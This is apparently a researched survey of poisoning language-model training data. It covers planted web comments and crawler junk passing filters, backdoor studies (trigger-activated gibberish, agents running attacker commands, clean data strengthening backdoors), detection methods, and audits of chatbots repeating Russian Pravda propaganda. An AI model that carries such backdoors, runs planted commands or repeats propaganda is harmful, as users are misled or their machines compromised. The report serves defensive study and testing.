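Graf and colleagues assume an attacker needs to plant 250 poisoned documents, because an earlier experiment created a backdoor with that many. At an inclusion rate of 0.134%, the attacker would have to try about 186,000 pages (250 / 0.00134). Most of those pages have no comments and need only a quick look. The attacker would post on about 6,300 of them, which an automated program could easily do.

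An attacker would probably have to try more pages than this. The 3.4% includes every page with comments, even if a stranger can't post there. In a separate, larger sample of pages with comments, only 23% had forms that required no account. If that share holds in the main sample, an attacker without accounts would have to try about 820,000 pages. The estimate also leaves out spam protection and moderators, who may delete a comment before the crawler arrives. Graf and colleagues posted comments only on their own test sites. They also tested only one set of filters, and commercial developers may crawl and filter differently.

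The filters rejected about 19 of every 20 pages whose planted comments had survived extraction, but mostly for reasons unrelated to the comments. The pass rate was 5.5% with planted comments and 7.2% with the genuine comments left in place, a difference the team does not consider significant. The English filter, for instance, removes pages in other languages. The quality filter scores the whole page, so two or three false sentences under a long article may hardly affect the result.

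One planted comment, which claimed that gravity does not exist in Australia, passed every stage, and its page scored about 300 times the quality filter's minimum. The team also had GPT-4.1 rewrite comments over several rounds, using feedback on which versions had passed, but the rewritten comments did not survive significantly more often. The page around a false comment about hail would therefore mostly determine whether the comment reached the training data.

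### Adverts and rewriting

Advertising networks also let strangers put text on other people's pages, but Graf and colleagues found that these adverts almost never reach the training text. A page usually contains an empty space for an advert, which the browser fills by running a small program when somebody opens the page. Common Crawl saves the page without running it. Of more than a million advertising spaces on 330,567 stored pages, 93% were empty and none contained a text advert.

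The result was the same when the team loaded 10,000 pages in a full browser. Most adverts appeared, but usually in a separate frame whose contents do not become part of the page's text. The few ad spaces with readable text contained Google's automatic topic suggestions or stray code, but nothing written by an advertiser. The test left out sponsored articles, which are part of the page's own text but normally need the site owner's approval.

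Some developers have a language model rewrite web pages in cleaner prose before training on them. To test how this affects planted text, Graf and colleagues had GPT-4o-mini paraphrase pages in the style of Wikipedia.

| Planted text | Share that survived rewriting |
|---|---|
| Random characters after a trigger phrase | 1.2% |
| A question repeated word for word | 1.0% |
| Trigger phrase attached to a harmful answer | 6.7% |
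| The harmful answer itself | 70.0% |
| A claim that one company is better than another | 65.3% |

Rewriting pages with a language model works well against backdoors that depend on an odd string of characters, because the model removes the string. But it keeps most ordinary claims, since a good paraphrase is supposed to preserve the meaning. Rewriting a whole crawl also means paying to run the model over billions of pages, which a developer may not want to do for security alone.

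### Separating, down-weighting and comparing

Graf and colleagues propose three ways for developers to limit planted comments. They tested none of them, and nobody else appears to have published a test.

The first option is to have the extraction program separate comments from the main text, so that the developer can drop them or filter them more strictly. Dropping them all would remove the false comment about hail, but also the reply that corrected it, and forum pages would lose most of their useful text. The program would also have to recognise comments on many different kinds of site.

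*Beyond a Single Extractor* (2026) reports that developers have paid little attention to extraction compared with filtering, and found that the choice of extraction program made a substantial difference for tables and computer code. In *AICC* (2025), a model trained on text from a new extractor averaged 50.8% on 13 tests, against 49.7% with another extractor. Removing comments might also raise or lower a model's scores, and a developer would need to train models with and without the comments to find out.

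A cruder option is to give less weight to pages that anyone can add to. Only 3.4% of the sampled pages had comments, so dropping all those pages would make the crawl slightly smaller. But the pages lost would be forums and blogs, where people describe repairs, illnesses and jobs from first-hand experience. Wikipedia would need an exemption, since almost anyone can edit it.

Developers could also compare crawls of the same page and flag pages with new comments. They would have to store and match several crawls, and they would flag nearly every active discussion, because genuine comments are new too. They also couldn't check pages that the crawler has visited only once. Olmo 3's removal of near-copies may even help the attacker, because it keeps the most recently crawled version, which is the most likely to include a recent comment.

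Website owners can require accounts, limit how often one person posts, and remove repetitive messages. Spam annoys readers, so owners already have a reason to take these steps, though strict rules also discourage genuine comments. In the larger sample, 85% of the pages with comments used WordPress, a popular program for running websites, so safer default settings in WordPress could protect many sites.

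### Junk served to crawlers

Some website owners feed crawlers bad text on purpose, usually to protest against AI companies or to stop them from copying the site. A service called Poison Fountain writes faulty text and computer code that owners can set up their sites to send to crawlers. Futurism reported that the project aims to sabotage AI models. It also reported that the project's members work for major American AI companies, citing a source of the technology site The Register.

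Crawler mazes like Nepenthes mainly waste a crawler's time. Zhang, Jiang and colleagues, in *Anti-AI in the Wild*, ran Iocaine, a similar program, on their own computer. Their test crawler finished an ordinary site after 395 requests. In the maze, it reached its limit of 1,500 requests with 5,053 addresses left to visit.

The team also checked 322 samples of Poison Fountain's output by hand and found an error in 68% of them, though the text otherwise read normally. One news story mentioned the "Fort Worth Astros", a baseball team that does not exist, and a technical guide referred to an unreleased version of the programming language Python.

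Little of this material has reached Common Crawl. Between January and June 2026, the crawl stored 564 different junk documents from the eight sites that Zhang and colleagues checked. A Nepenthes maze supplied 495 of these, a blogger's home-made maze 55, and Poison Fountain 14. The people who built the tools ran all three sites. Common Crawl had no record of the one site the team checked where somebody else had installed Poison Fountain. The team looked for sites on Reddit, so it may have missed others that nobody has mentioned there.

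Some site owners do not want to reach every crawler. By default, *Discourse Poison Fountain*, an add-on for forum software, adds its junk pages to robots.txt, a file listing pages that crawlers should avoid. Crawlers that obey the file therefore do not collect the junk.

Zhang and colleagues then tested how much junk would pass the filters of three well-known text collections. Common Crawl had stored the maze pages in this table.

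| Text | FineWeb | C4 | DCLM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poison Fountain prose | 13.0% | 50.8% | 0.1% |
| Nepenthes maze pages | 3.0% | 6.1% | 5.9% |
| Genuine technical documentation | 0.3% | 55.3% | 0.2% |
| Unfiltered crawl pages in all languages | 8.7% | 15.3% | 0.2% |

The last row is low partly because only 28% of those pages were in English. Of the English pages, 33% passed FineWeb's filters and 47% passed C4's. FineWeb therefore removed a larger share of Poison Fountain's prose than of ordinary English pages, while C4 removed about the same share of both.

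But nearly all the removals of Poison Fountain's prose came from a single rule that checks the form of words, not whether the text is true. Most of the prose imitates technical documentation, and the same rule removed genuine documentation even more often. Applied on its own, DCLM's quality classifier accepted 43% of Poison Fountain's prose but only 11% of genuine English web pages. The blogger's maze shows how much the format of a page matters. Its text is as meaningless as that of Nepenthes, yet 69% of its stored pages passed FineWeb's filters.

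Computer code passed more easily. Zhang and colleagues ran Poison Fountain's code through the filters for the training data of StarCoder2, a family of language models that write code. The filters accepted 93.6% of it, compared with 95.0% of ordinary code from GitHub, a site where programmers share their work. But the code in that training data comes from public repositories like those on GitHub, not web pages, so someone would first have to upload the faulty code to a repository.

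FineWeb includes at least one Nepenthes page, the one with the Red Sox sentence, so junk can get into a published collection. Zhang and colleagues did not train a model on any of the junk text. Poison Fountain generates new text for every request, and each error the team confirmed appeared only once in 2,000 documents. That makes the output hard to remove by searching for copies, but it also makes a model less likely to learn any particular error, so someone who wanted a model to learn one false claim would have to repeat it.

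### Looking for poison directly

Developers could add a filter that looks for poison instead of poor writing. Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, argue that it would have to catch nearly all the poison, since a small number of documents can be enough. Poison written as ordinary prose also gives such a filter little to detect. An imperfect filter would still make an attack harder. If it caught nine of every ten planted comments, the attacker in Graf and colleagues' estimate would have to try about 1.9 million pages instead of 186,000.

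Such filters have had mixed results in tests. *The Privacy Fallacy of Crowdsourced Fine-Tuning* (2026) added 100 poisoned examples to 5,040 ordinary ones and tried three programs that look for unusual text. Most settings found none of the poison, and the best one missed more than half. *TraceGuard* (2026) reports that a filter designed for multimodal data, such as images with captions, found a large share of the poison in 19 test collections.

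Planted text would be much rarer in a web crawl than in the first of these tests, where it made up about 2% of the examples. Olmo 3's developers had 9.7 billion documents after removing duplicates. If a filter wrongly flagged one in a thousand harmless documents, it would flag about 9.7 million, along with any of the 250 poisoned ones it caught. A developer could delete everything flagged, but there would be too many documents for people to read to find out who had planted what.

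## How much poisoned text changes a trained model

Planted text that gets past the filters may still make little difference to the finished model. Researchers measure its effect by training one model with a known amount of poisoned text and another with none, then comparing the two. The amount an attacker needs depends heavily on what they want the model to do.

### Three kinds of effect

To measure a backdoor, researchers run the same prompts with and without its trigger, the phrase that activates it, and count how often the unwanted behaviour occurs. Many experiments use gibberish as the unwanted behaviour because software can recognise it from its perplexity, a measure of how badly a language model predicts a text. A perplexity of 100 means roughly that the average token had a probability of 1%.

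Poisoned text can also make a model state a false fact or favour one company, without a trigger. To measure this, researchers write pairs of sentences with the names swapped, such as "HP makes more reliable printers than Epson" and "Epson makes more reliable printers than HP". They count how often the model gives the higher probability to the version the attacker wants. A model that favours neither company would do so about half the time, so the effect of the poison is the difference between the poisoned model's rate and the clean model's.

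General damage means that the model gets worse at ordinary text, as Llama did after training on junk tweets. Halder, Dey and Pehlevan (2026), in *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning*, measure it as the relative rise in perplexity on clean text:

Δ = (perplexity of the poisoned model / perplexity of the clean model) − 1

In experiments by Halder and colleagues, the damage, Δ, grew approximately as C × ε^a, where ε is the poisoned share of the training tokens and C and a are numbers fitted to the results. If a is 1, doubling the poisoned share doubles the damage, and if a is 2, it quadruples the damage. Both C and a changed with the size of the model and the length of training, so the damage to one model cannot be predicted directly from the damage to another. The researchers used larger doses than studies of backdoors do because they were looking for a decline in the model as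 a whole.

Researchers also count doses in different ways. Some give the poisoned share of all training tokens, some the number of poisoned documents, and some the false share of the statements about one fact. Churina, Chebrolu and Jaidka (2025), in *Layer of Truth*, used the last measure when they continued training finished models only on text about 52 facts. The models favoured the false answer in 5% to 9% of cases when 10% of the statements were false, in 27% to 33% when half were, and in over 55% when at least 90% were. Because a single fact takes up a tiny part of a web crawl, 10% of the statements about it can be much less text than the 0.1% dose in most studies of pretraining. On an obscure subject, an attacker or a state news agency could supply far more than 10% of the available text.

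### Poison as a share of the training text

Zhang, Rando and colleagues (2024), in *Persistent Pre-training Poisoning of LLMs*, were the first to track the effects of poisoned pretraining data in a finished chatbot. They trained models with 604 million to 7 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens, of which 0.1%, or 100 million, were poison. The poisoned documents looked like chats between a user and an assistant. They then post-trained the models on clean data for helpfulness and safety, and tested whether four attacks still worked.

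| Attack | Needs a trigger | Result after post-training |
|---|---|---|
| Produce gibberish | Yes | Survived, with gibberish for up to 100% of prompts |
| Repeat the prompt, including any private instructions | Yes | Survived, and worked better in larger models |
| Favour a product or a false comparison | No | Survived as a consistent bias |
| Answer harmful requests | Yes | No measurable increase in unsafe answers |

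One model that had learned false comparisons wrote that Texas is slightly smaller than California. The attack on safety training failed, but its trigger often made the model's answers incoherent. Without the trigger, the models poisoned to produce gibberish wrote as well as clean ones, so ordinary testing would not have revealed the backdoor.

The team tested lower poisoning rates only for the gibberish attack. It worked about as well at 0.01% as at 0.1%, and still clearly survived post-training at 0.001%, or one token in 100,000.

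Zhang and colleagues argued that an attacker could poison 0.1% of a model's training data through Wikipedia alone. Wikipedia made up 4.3% of the training data they considered, and an attacker could alter an estimated 6.5% of Wikipedia, or about 0.27% of the training data. But developers now use much more web text, so the same edits would make up less than 0.003% of Olmo 3's pretraining mix. That is below the dose in the table but above the lowest dose at which the gibberish attack survived.

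### 250 documents

If an attacker must poison a fixed share of the training text, larger collections take more work to poison. For Olmo 3, 0.1% of the training text would be almost 6 billion tokens. *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-Constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025) tested whether larger collections offer this protection.

The researchers trained models with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters on 20 tokens per parameter, a common ratio for using computing power efficiently. They also trained the two smaller sizes on half and double that amount, so the training sets ranged from 6 billion to 260 billion tokens. Each set contained 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents at random positions. Each poisoned document began with ordinary text, followed by the trigger and then gibberish. The researchers trained every combination three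 times, for a total of 72 models.

With 250 documents, models of every size learned to write gibberish after the trigger. The trigger raised the perplexity of their output by more than 200, when a rise of 50 already means noticeably broken text. With 100 documents the attack failed. The documents averaged 1,680 tokens, so the poison came to:

250 × 1,680 = 420,000 tokens

For the 600-million-parameter model, trained on 12 billion tokens, the poisoned share was:

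420,000 / 12,000,000,000 = 0.0035%

For the 13-billion-parameter model, trained on 260 billion tokens, it was:

420,000 / 260,000,000,000 = 0.00016%

The poisoned share of the training text fell to less than a twentieth of its earlier level, yet the attack worked about equally well. If the attacker had needed to poison 0.0035% of the text each time, the largest model would have required about 5,400 poisoned documents, and a model trained on as much text as Olmo 3 about 124,000. A fixed count worries people more than a fixed share because adding clean text doesn't weaken the attack, while a larger crawl includes more pages where attackers can plant poison.

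One likely reason is that the trigger phrase appears only in the poisoned documents, so even billions of clean documents give the model no conflicting examples of what follows it. Larger models also tend to learn more from each example, which may make up for the smaller share of poisoned text.

Souly and colleagues found the same pattern when they continued training a 6.9-billion-parameter model with some text that switched from English to German after a trigger. The attack's success depended mainly on how many poisoned examples the model had processed, whether these made up 0.1% or 5% of the text. They also fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B (gave the finished model a little extra training) to answer harmful requests when a trigger was present. Increasing the clean examples from 1,000 to 100,000 made little difference to the attack's success.

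The team acknowledges limits to these results. Gibberish and a change of language are simple, low-stakes behaviours, and more complicated ones may need more poison. Commercial models can be far larger than 13 billion parameters. The team did not put its poisoned pretrained models through realistic post-training, although further clean training slowly weakened the switch to German.

Document length may matter too. The estimate of how many web pages an attacker would have to try assumes that 250 planted comments are enough. Those comments were only a few dozen words long, and this experiment does not show that 250 such short texts would work as well as documents of 1,680 tokens.

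### Harder behaviours and clean text

Hu and colleagues tried to plant a more dangerous backdoor, which makes an agent run an attacker's command on the user's computer. An agent is a model that uses tools to carry out tasks, in this case by typing commands. They trained three models on 100 billion tokens with 0.1% poisoned text, then post-trained them as agents on clean data. They ran each test prompt 32 times per model and counted the attack as successful on that prompt if the model wrote the attacker's command at least once.

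When the trigger was an ordinary kind of file path, the attack succeeded on 13.1% of prompts for the smallest model, with 0.6 billion parameters, and 92.7% for the largest, with 4 billion. When it was a rare string of symbols, the attack succeeded on only 2.1% and 10.5%. The poisoned 4-billion-parameter models averaged 58.5% on general tests after pretraining, compared with 58.3% for the clean model, so these tests did not reveal the poisoning.

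In one series of runs with the rare string, reducing the poison from 0.1% to 0.0005% of the tokens cut the attack's success rate from 20.0% to 1.4%. The lower dose was still 2,500 documents, ten times the 250 that were enough for the gibberish attack. So 250 is not a general threshold, and an attacker with a more ambitious goal may need many more documents. A backdoor that works on 1.4% of prompts could still matter in a product with millions of users.

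Clean text can even strengthen a backdoor during fine-tuning. In one experiment in *Homeopathic Learning* (Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues, 2026), the poison was 600 requests from "Michael" for the name of a bird, each answered with a name that has been out of use since the 19th century. After training on these alone, at most 10% of the model's answers to Michael on other subjects sounded like the 19th century. When the team added 20,000 clean examples, in which users with other names received modern bird names, the rate rose to about 72% for Michael but stayed low for other names.

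Clarke and colleagues suggest that the clean examples provide a contrast. If every example pairs a user named Michael with an old bird name, the model can learn to use old names for birds whoever is asking. When other users get modern names, only the name "Michael" accounts for the difference. The clean examples had to resemble the poisoned ones, as unrelated instructions did not have this effect, and the attack still required a minimum number of poisoned examples. A developer who tests a suspicious dataset by training on it alone could therefore find no backdoor, then create one by mixing the dataset with clean data.

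### Preferences after instruction tuning

A preference for one company differs from a backdoor because ordinary text can contradict it. In *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, Graf and colleagues trained models with 65 million to 1.3 billion parameters on text that favoured one company in a pair, such as Boeing over Airbus. They planted 40 questions and answers for each pair and tested the models on 20 others. They then applied instruction tuning, a part of post-training, using unpoisoned data. For the largest model, the table shows the change in score relative to the clean model.

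| Poisoned share of tokens | After pretraining | After instruction tuning |
|---|---|---|
| 0.001% | +11.2 points | +2.3 points |
| 0.01% | +18.7 points | +3.3 points |
| 0.1% | +19.0 points | +2.6 points |

After pretraining, the model favoured the attacker's company in 71.5% of comparisons at the highest dose, compared with 52.5% without poison. Raising the amount of poison to ten times the middle dose barely increased this preference. Instruction tuning then removed most of the effect at every dose. The remaining two or three percentage points could partly be due to chance, because there were so few test questions.

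Larger models lost more of the preference after instruction tuning. At the highest dose, the smallest model kept about 40% of the shift and the largest less than 15%. When Graf and colleagues removed the labels that marked the poison as a conversation, it worked about as well during pretraining, but the effect disappeared in the largest model after tuning. Text without labels is harder for a filter to recognise, so an attacker may have to choose between getting past the filter and having a lasting effect.

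Together with the 250-document result, these runs suggest that a small amount of planted text can change a model during pretraining without changing the chatbot that people use. The 0.001% dose was about 520,000 tokens, slightly more than the 420,000 in the gibberish experiment. But Souly and colleagues tested their models before post-training, and at that stage the preference for a company was also still strong in these runs.

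However, post-training did not remove the gibberish backdoor in the 2024 experiments or the agent's harmful command. This may be because clean post-training never uses the trigger, so it does not train the model to behave differently when the trigger appears. Safety training does include harmful requests, which may be why the attack on refusals failed.

The evidence conflicts on whether preferences survive post-training. Zhang and colleagues found that they did in models of up to 7 billion parameters, but the team used different post-training data. The effect of model size is also unsettled, because larger models kept more of the agent backdoor but less of the preference for a company. No one has published a comparable test on a model of commercial size.

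### False medical claims

In *Medical large language models are vulnerable to data-poisoning attacks*, Alber, Yang and colleagues (2025) studied false statements that could injure somebody, using The Pile, a public collection of training data. TechSpot reports that they chose 60 topics from general medicine, neurosurgery and medications, which appeared in about 4.5% of The Pile's documents, and had GPT-3.5 write convincing misinformation about them.

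The team first replaced 0.5% or 1% of the material on one of the three fields. The models also gave more harmful answers on medical subjects outside the attack. The team then replaced only 0.001% of all training tokens. According to Futurism's *Poison the AI Well*, this meant replacing one million of 100 billion tokens with 2,000 articles, and it produced 4.8% more harmful content. TechSpot reports that more than 7% of the answers at this level contained incorrect information. Clean models also make medical mistakes, so the 4.8% increase is the better measure of the poison's effect.

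The poisoned models scored about as well as clean ones on five standard medical tests, which cover only a limited set of facts. TechSpot also reports that neither changing the prompts nor further instruction tuning repaired the models. This differs from the result for company preferences, perhaps because general instructions seldom mention a particular drug or operation.

The team estimated that an attack on Llama 2, trained on 2 trillion tokens, would take 40,000 articles and cost less than $100. That estimate assumes that false articles must make up the same share of a larger collection. If a fixed number were enough, the attack would take 2,000, but the evidence for a fixed number comes from backdoor attacks. Accurate medical articles contradict the false ones, so the number of accurate articles may well affect how many false ones an attacker needs.

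As a remedy, Alber and colleagues proposed checking a model's answers instead of the model. Their program picks out the medical terms in an answer and looks up the stated relationship between them in a knowledge graph, a database of links such as which drug treats which disease. It flags any claim the graph does not support. The program caught 91.9% of harmful content. *Challenges of Implementing LLMs in Clinical Practice*, a review of medical language models, gives the program's precision as 81.3%, so about one flag in five was a false alarm.

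NYU Langone, the team's hospital, says the check can run on ordinary computers and screen answers almost as the model writes them. But it needs a correct, up-to-date graph, and it could wrongly flag a new treatment that nobody has added. Many subjects have no such graph, and an answer that correctly links a drug to a disease could still give an unsafe dose.

### Finding and removing poison

Ideally, a developer would find a backdoor before releasing a model. In *ToxScreen*, Hughes, Xing and colleagues (2026) built about 800 models with known backdoors to test whether this is possible. They assumed that the defender can inspect the model's parameters and knows which behaviour to look for, but doesn't have the training data or know the trigger.

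The most successful method was a simple search in which the team inserted about 24,000 tokens into test prompts, one at a time, and ranked them by how often each produced the bad behaviour. This found the trigger wherever the backdoor worked well. But the team had added the real trigger to the list of candidates, which a defender could not do, and a list of single tokens would miss a trigger made of several words. Three methods that used the model's internal calculations to construct a trigger never found the right one. They did find other strings that made the model misbehave, and Hughes and colleagues suggest treating a model as suspicious if it is unusually easy to manipulate.

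The audit in *Localize-and-Detect* (2026) looks for poison that affects a particular task. Even when given the task to check, it detected only 61 to 64 of 108 poisoned models across three runs. It also flagged one of 30 clean models. Poison was hardest to detect at the lowest of three doses, where the audit caught 11 or 12 of 36 poisoned models.

Other researchers are working on removing backdoors. *Removing the NEEDLE in the Haystack* (2026) proposes editing the model's parameters, and *Backdoor Unlearning Generalization* (2026) addresses triggers the defender does not know. For agents, Hu and colleagues recommend checking each action before it takes effect, for example by asking a person to confirm risky commands. Such checks can stop a harmful command even if nobody knows the trigger, but they would not stop a chatbot from giving a false answer.

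A false belief has no trigger to search for, and asking the model about the fact directly can be misleading, as Tian and Rizoiu (2026) found in *Misinformation Without Triggers*. They trained eight models on false statements such as "The capital of France is Berlin", with 1,000 statements for each fact. In direct tests, the models favoured the false capital 95.8% to 100% of the time. The researchers then picked the capital from eight cities using the models' answers to a series of yes-or-no questions. This method chose the false capital only 1.7 to 14.4 percentage points more often than it did with models trained on true statements. Some models that passed the direct test still led to wrong choices, and training on the true facts restored the direct answers but not all the choices.

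Facebook posts about the Australian bushfires of 2019–20 caused a similar problem. The posts falsely claimed that police had arrested more than 180 people for arson. Police had taken legal action against 183 people over fires of all kinds and charged 24 of them over deliberately lit ones. After a model was trained on the posts, 15 of its 36 answers included the claim that there had been arson arrests, compared with 1 of 36 after training on neutral text. These answers often left out the false number, so a developer who asked only how many people police had arrested could have missed the false story.

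## State propaganda in training data and in answers

In these experiments, researchers poisoned the models themselves, so they knew what text they had planted. Nobody outside the AI companies knows how much real propaganda a commercial model has learned, so researchers study chatbots' answers and the public collections of web text that developers draw on. Much of this work concerns Pravda, a network of Russian websites named after the Russian word for "truth".

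### The Pravda network

The Pravda network only republishes material from Russian state media, official websites and pro-Kremlin Telegram channels. CheckFirst, a Finnish company that tracks it, has collected more than 15 million of the network's articles from 88 websites in 47 languages, as Nelly P. (2026) reports in *Introducing our new Pravda network dataset*. Viginum, a French agency that monitors foreign disinformation, exposed the network in February 2024 and linked it to TigerWeb, an IT company in Russian-occupied Crimea. The European Union sanctioned TigerWeb and its founder in July 2025, but the sites kept publishing.

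Hardly anyone reads the sites of one Moscow-based propaganda network. *A well-funded Moscow-based global ‘news’ network has infected Western artificial intelligence tools* (2025), a report by NewsGuard, a company that rates the reliability of news sites, says that one of the network's English-language sites had 955 visitors a month, while the site of RT, a Russian state broadcaster, had an estimated 14.4 million. The American Sunlight Project, a US nonprofit, estimated that the network published at least 3.6 million articles a year and concluded that it was probably writing for machines. The nonprofit called this tactic "LLM grooming", which means publishing false claims in bulk so that language models learn them in training or find them in a search.

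The evidence for this intention is circumstantial. John Mark Dougan, an American propagandist in Moscow, told Russian officials in January 2025 that pushing Russian narratives could "change worldwide AI". NewsGuard connects him to false claims that the network has spread, but not to running it. *Pravda in the pipeline*, an April 2026 audit by the Atlantic Council's DFRLab, points out that the English-language site publishes a sitemap, a directory that helps crawlers find every page. But ordinary news sites publish sitemaps too. Kremlin campaigns often exaggerate their influence to justify their budgets, according to *LLMs grooming or data voids?* (Alyukov, Makhortykh and colleagues, 2025). Millions of articles would look impressive in a funding request whether or not AI systems ever used them.

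### One answer in three, or one in twenty

In March 2025 NewsGuard reported that ten leading chatbots had repeated false claims from the network in a third of their responses. In April Alyukov and colleagues tested four of those chatbots and found that only 5% of responses supported a false claim.

| | NewsGuard | Alyukov and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Chatbots | 10 | 4 |
| Questions | 15 false claims, each tested with three prompts | 13 yes-or-no questions |
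| Responses | 450 | 416 |
| Repeated or supported a false claim | 33.6% | 5.0% |
| Linked to a Pravda site | 12.4% | 8.2% |

The wording of the questions probably explains much of the gap. One of NewsGuard's prompts was "Why did Zelensky ban Truth Social?" Ukraine's president had not banned Truth Social, Donald Trump's social network, because it had never been available in Ukraine. Six of the ten chatbots accepted the premise and explained the ban. Alyukov and colleagues instead asked whether Zelensky had banned it and requested a yes or no, which invites a chatbot to check the claim.

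A third of NewsGuard's prompts were also written as if by a propagandist asking for help to spread the claim, and some included instructions for getting around the chatbot's safeguards. These prompts test whether a chatbot will help someone spread a false claim, not whether it misleads an ordinary user. Alyukov and colleagues used no such prompts, and three of their 13 questions concerned broad claims that news organisations have often debunked, such as the claim that NATO forces are fighting in Ukraine.

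NewsGuard also scored more strictly. It counted a response as misinformation if the chatbot repeated the claim with only a warning to be cautious, whereas Alyukov and colleagues counted only responses that confirmed the claim. Their 416 responses covered only 13 questions, which they put to each chatbot eight times. NewsGuard did not publish its full set of prompts or its results for each chatbot, so outsiders can't compare the four chatbots that both teams tested.

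The two audits differ much less on how often the chatbots linked to Pravda sites. NewsGuard found links in 56 of 450 responses, and the other team found them in 34 of 416. About 150 of NewsGuard's responses repeated a false claim, but at most 56 of those linked to the network, so the figure of one in three doesn't measure the network's influence. Two of the chatbots never cite sources and may have used the network's pages without showing it. But the network copies its claims from elsewhere, and a chatbot could have found them there.

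### Data voids

Alyukov and colleagues argue that chatbots cite Pravda because of data voids, subjects on which reliable pages are scarce. The term originally described a weakness of search engines, and chatbots that search the web share that weakness. None of the 96 responses to the three broad questions linked to Pravda. Links appeared in 14 of 160 responses to the five questions taken from NewsGuard, and in 20 of 160 responses to five very specific questions. One of the specific questions asked whether the Pentagon supervises 13 biological weapons laboratories in Armenia, a claim that appeared only in pro-Kremlin sources. Links should have appeared for the broad questions too if flooding the web had made chatbots favour Pravda in general.

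Copilot produced 28 of the 34 links and Grok the other six, so the pattern may partly reflect how Copilot searches. Only four of the 34 responses used Pravda to support a false claim. About a third of the others presented its articles as one side of "conflicting reports", which gives an invented story more credit than it deserves.

The two explanations also overlap. An invented event starts out in a data void because honest reporters have no reason to write about something that didn't happen. A network that copies millions of articles on every subject will fill many of these voids without targeting any. Alyukov and colleagues accept that a campaign could target voids but doubt that Pravda does, since it also copies claims that mainstream media cover well.

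Neither audit shows what the models learned in training, because the chatbots could search the web and a link in an answer proves only that a search found the page.

### Later audits

NewsGuard's *AI Misinformation Monitor of Leading AI Chatbots* (2025) reports that chatbots failed to counter the network's claims 24% of the time in May 2025. The March figure was 52%. Both figures include responses that neither repeated nor debunked a claim. The chatbots may have improved, or the May claims may have been easier to counter.

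The Institute for Strategic Dialogue, a British think tank, asked four chatbots 300 questions in five European languages about the war in Ukraine. The Insider's *Study finds chatbots frequently cite Russian propaganda sources in responses* reports that nearly one in five answers referred to Russian state-controlled outlets. A chatbot may cite such an outlet to report Russia's position, so this figure doesn't measure how many answers were false.

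NPR's *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (2026) describes an experiment with NewsGuard that compared chatbots with ordinary search engines. In July 2026 the researchers asked six chatbots 30 questions about false stories from Russia, China and Iran. Half the questions were neutral and half assumed the story was true. On average, the chatbots debunked the story about three-quarters of the time. It was less common for a chatbot to leave the story entirely unchallenged than for a search engine to return a first page on which every relevant link repeated it. The AI summaries above search results did worse than the links.

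One false story claimed that the French magazine Le Point had reported on 20,000 Ukrainian soldiers staying in France illegally after medical treatment. Meta AI repeated the claim and added only in the sixth paragraph of its answer that it had found no official confirmation. NPR did not count this as a debunk, because the answer had to be correct at both the start and the end.

Claude had repeated the same Le Point story in April, citing a French Pravda site, when NewsGuard tested the free version. Marchl, Chomnalez and Blachez (2026) report in *Claude’s Foreign-Influence Problem* that Claude repeated pro-Kremlin claims in three of 20 answers to typical users, each time citing Russian state-affiliated sites. NewsGuard saw this as a sharp decline because Claude had made the fewest errors of ten chatbots in seven earlier audits, but three answers are too few to establish a trend. Marc Faddoul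 of AI Forensics, a nonprofit that audits algorithms, suggested that news coverage of Pravda may have helped the network. Articles that expose its sites often link to them, and search engines may treat those links as a sign of importance.

Models do worse on questions taken directly from propaganda. Demos, another British think tank, tested five models on 50 claims from the Foundation to Battle Injustice, a fake human rights group under EU sanctions. One claim was that Ukraine puts the bodies of dead soldiers in meat products. Nilsson-Julien (2026) reports in *AI chatbots citing Russian propaganda sourced from EU-sanctioned outlet* that 16.6% of responses endorsed the group's claims or treated them as part of a legitimate debate, and 52% rejected them. OpenAI objected that Demos had tested a retired model available only to developers, not ChatGPT.

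The highest rate comes from a test that deliberately chose data voids, which are topics with little reliable coverage. According to GDI's *Russia benefitting from Data Voids to influence LLMs* (2026), Claude Sonnet 5 and Mistral Large each repeated false or contested claims from Kremlin-aligned sites in about 70% of 128 answers. "Contested" is a broad category, so an answer may repeat such a claim without being wrong. Still, NPR's test asked only about stories that NewsGuard had already fact-checked, and the contrast between the two results supports the view that the supply of reliable pages matters a great deal.

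Refusals can also change how chatbots rank. In *As Chinese AI Models Gain Popularity in the West, Their Chatbots Fail*, Lin and Blachez (2026) found that Chinese chatbots failed to debunk pro-China falsehoods 53% of the time, compared with 24% for Western ones, mainly because the Chinese chatbots often declined to answer.

### Russian and Chinese pages in Common Crawl

Blocking a site in search doesn't remove what a model learned from it in training, so DFRLab looked for propaganda in Common Crawl. In November 2024 the archive held 37 pages from the English-language Pravda site, and a year later it held about 40,000.

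A single monthly crawl contains roughly 2 billion pages, so even if all 40,000 pages were in one crawl, they would make up 0.002% of it. They could be a much larger share of the text about an obscure subject. DFRLab expects the pages to skew future models and cites the finding that 250 documents can compromise a model. However, that experiment trained models to produce gibberish when they saw a trigger phrase and did not try to instill a political belief. The pages would also have to pass a developer's filters before being used for training.

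DFRLab tested whether a model had learned propaganda by giving it the opening sentence of an article and letting it continue. The team needed a large model that had not been trained to chat, and chose Meta's Llama 3.1 405B Base. That model's training data ends in December 2023, before the Pravda network published most of its articles, so the team could not test those and used older propaganda instead.

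The model completed a January 2023 RT article almost word for word. The article repeated a false claim about American biological weapons laboratories in Ukraine, and Common Crawl had stored it at least 17 times that year. In the same test, the model did not reproduce text from Reliable Russian News, a site belonging to the Russian operation Doppelgänger. Common Crawl had stored nearly 10,000 of the site's pages, but Meta's filters may have removed them.

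Glassbridge is a group of Chinese public relations firms that spread state media under other names. Common Crawl did not capture the text of its articles, because the text appears only after a browser runs a program on the page. Common Crawl did capture press releases on Glassbridge sites, and a language model completed one from a Chinese state broadcaster almost exactly.

A long, nearly exact completion is strong evidence that the text was in the training data, because a model is very unlikely to produce the same paragraphs by chance. It doesn't show which site the text came from, since other sites may have copied the article. It also doesn't show that the model would repeat the claim when someone asks about the laboratories, because a model can memorize a false article and still answer correctly if it has learned from many accurate ones.

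A failed completion proves even less, because models memorise only a small part of their training data, mostly text that they have processed many times. Llama may have trained on Reliable Russian News and learned its claims without being able to reproduce an article.

### Scripted news from China

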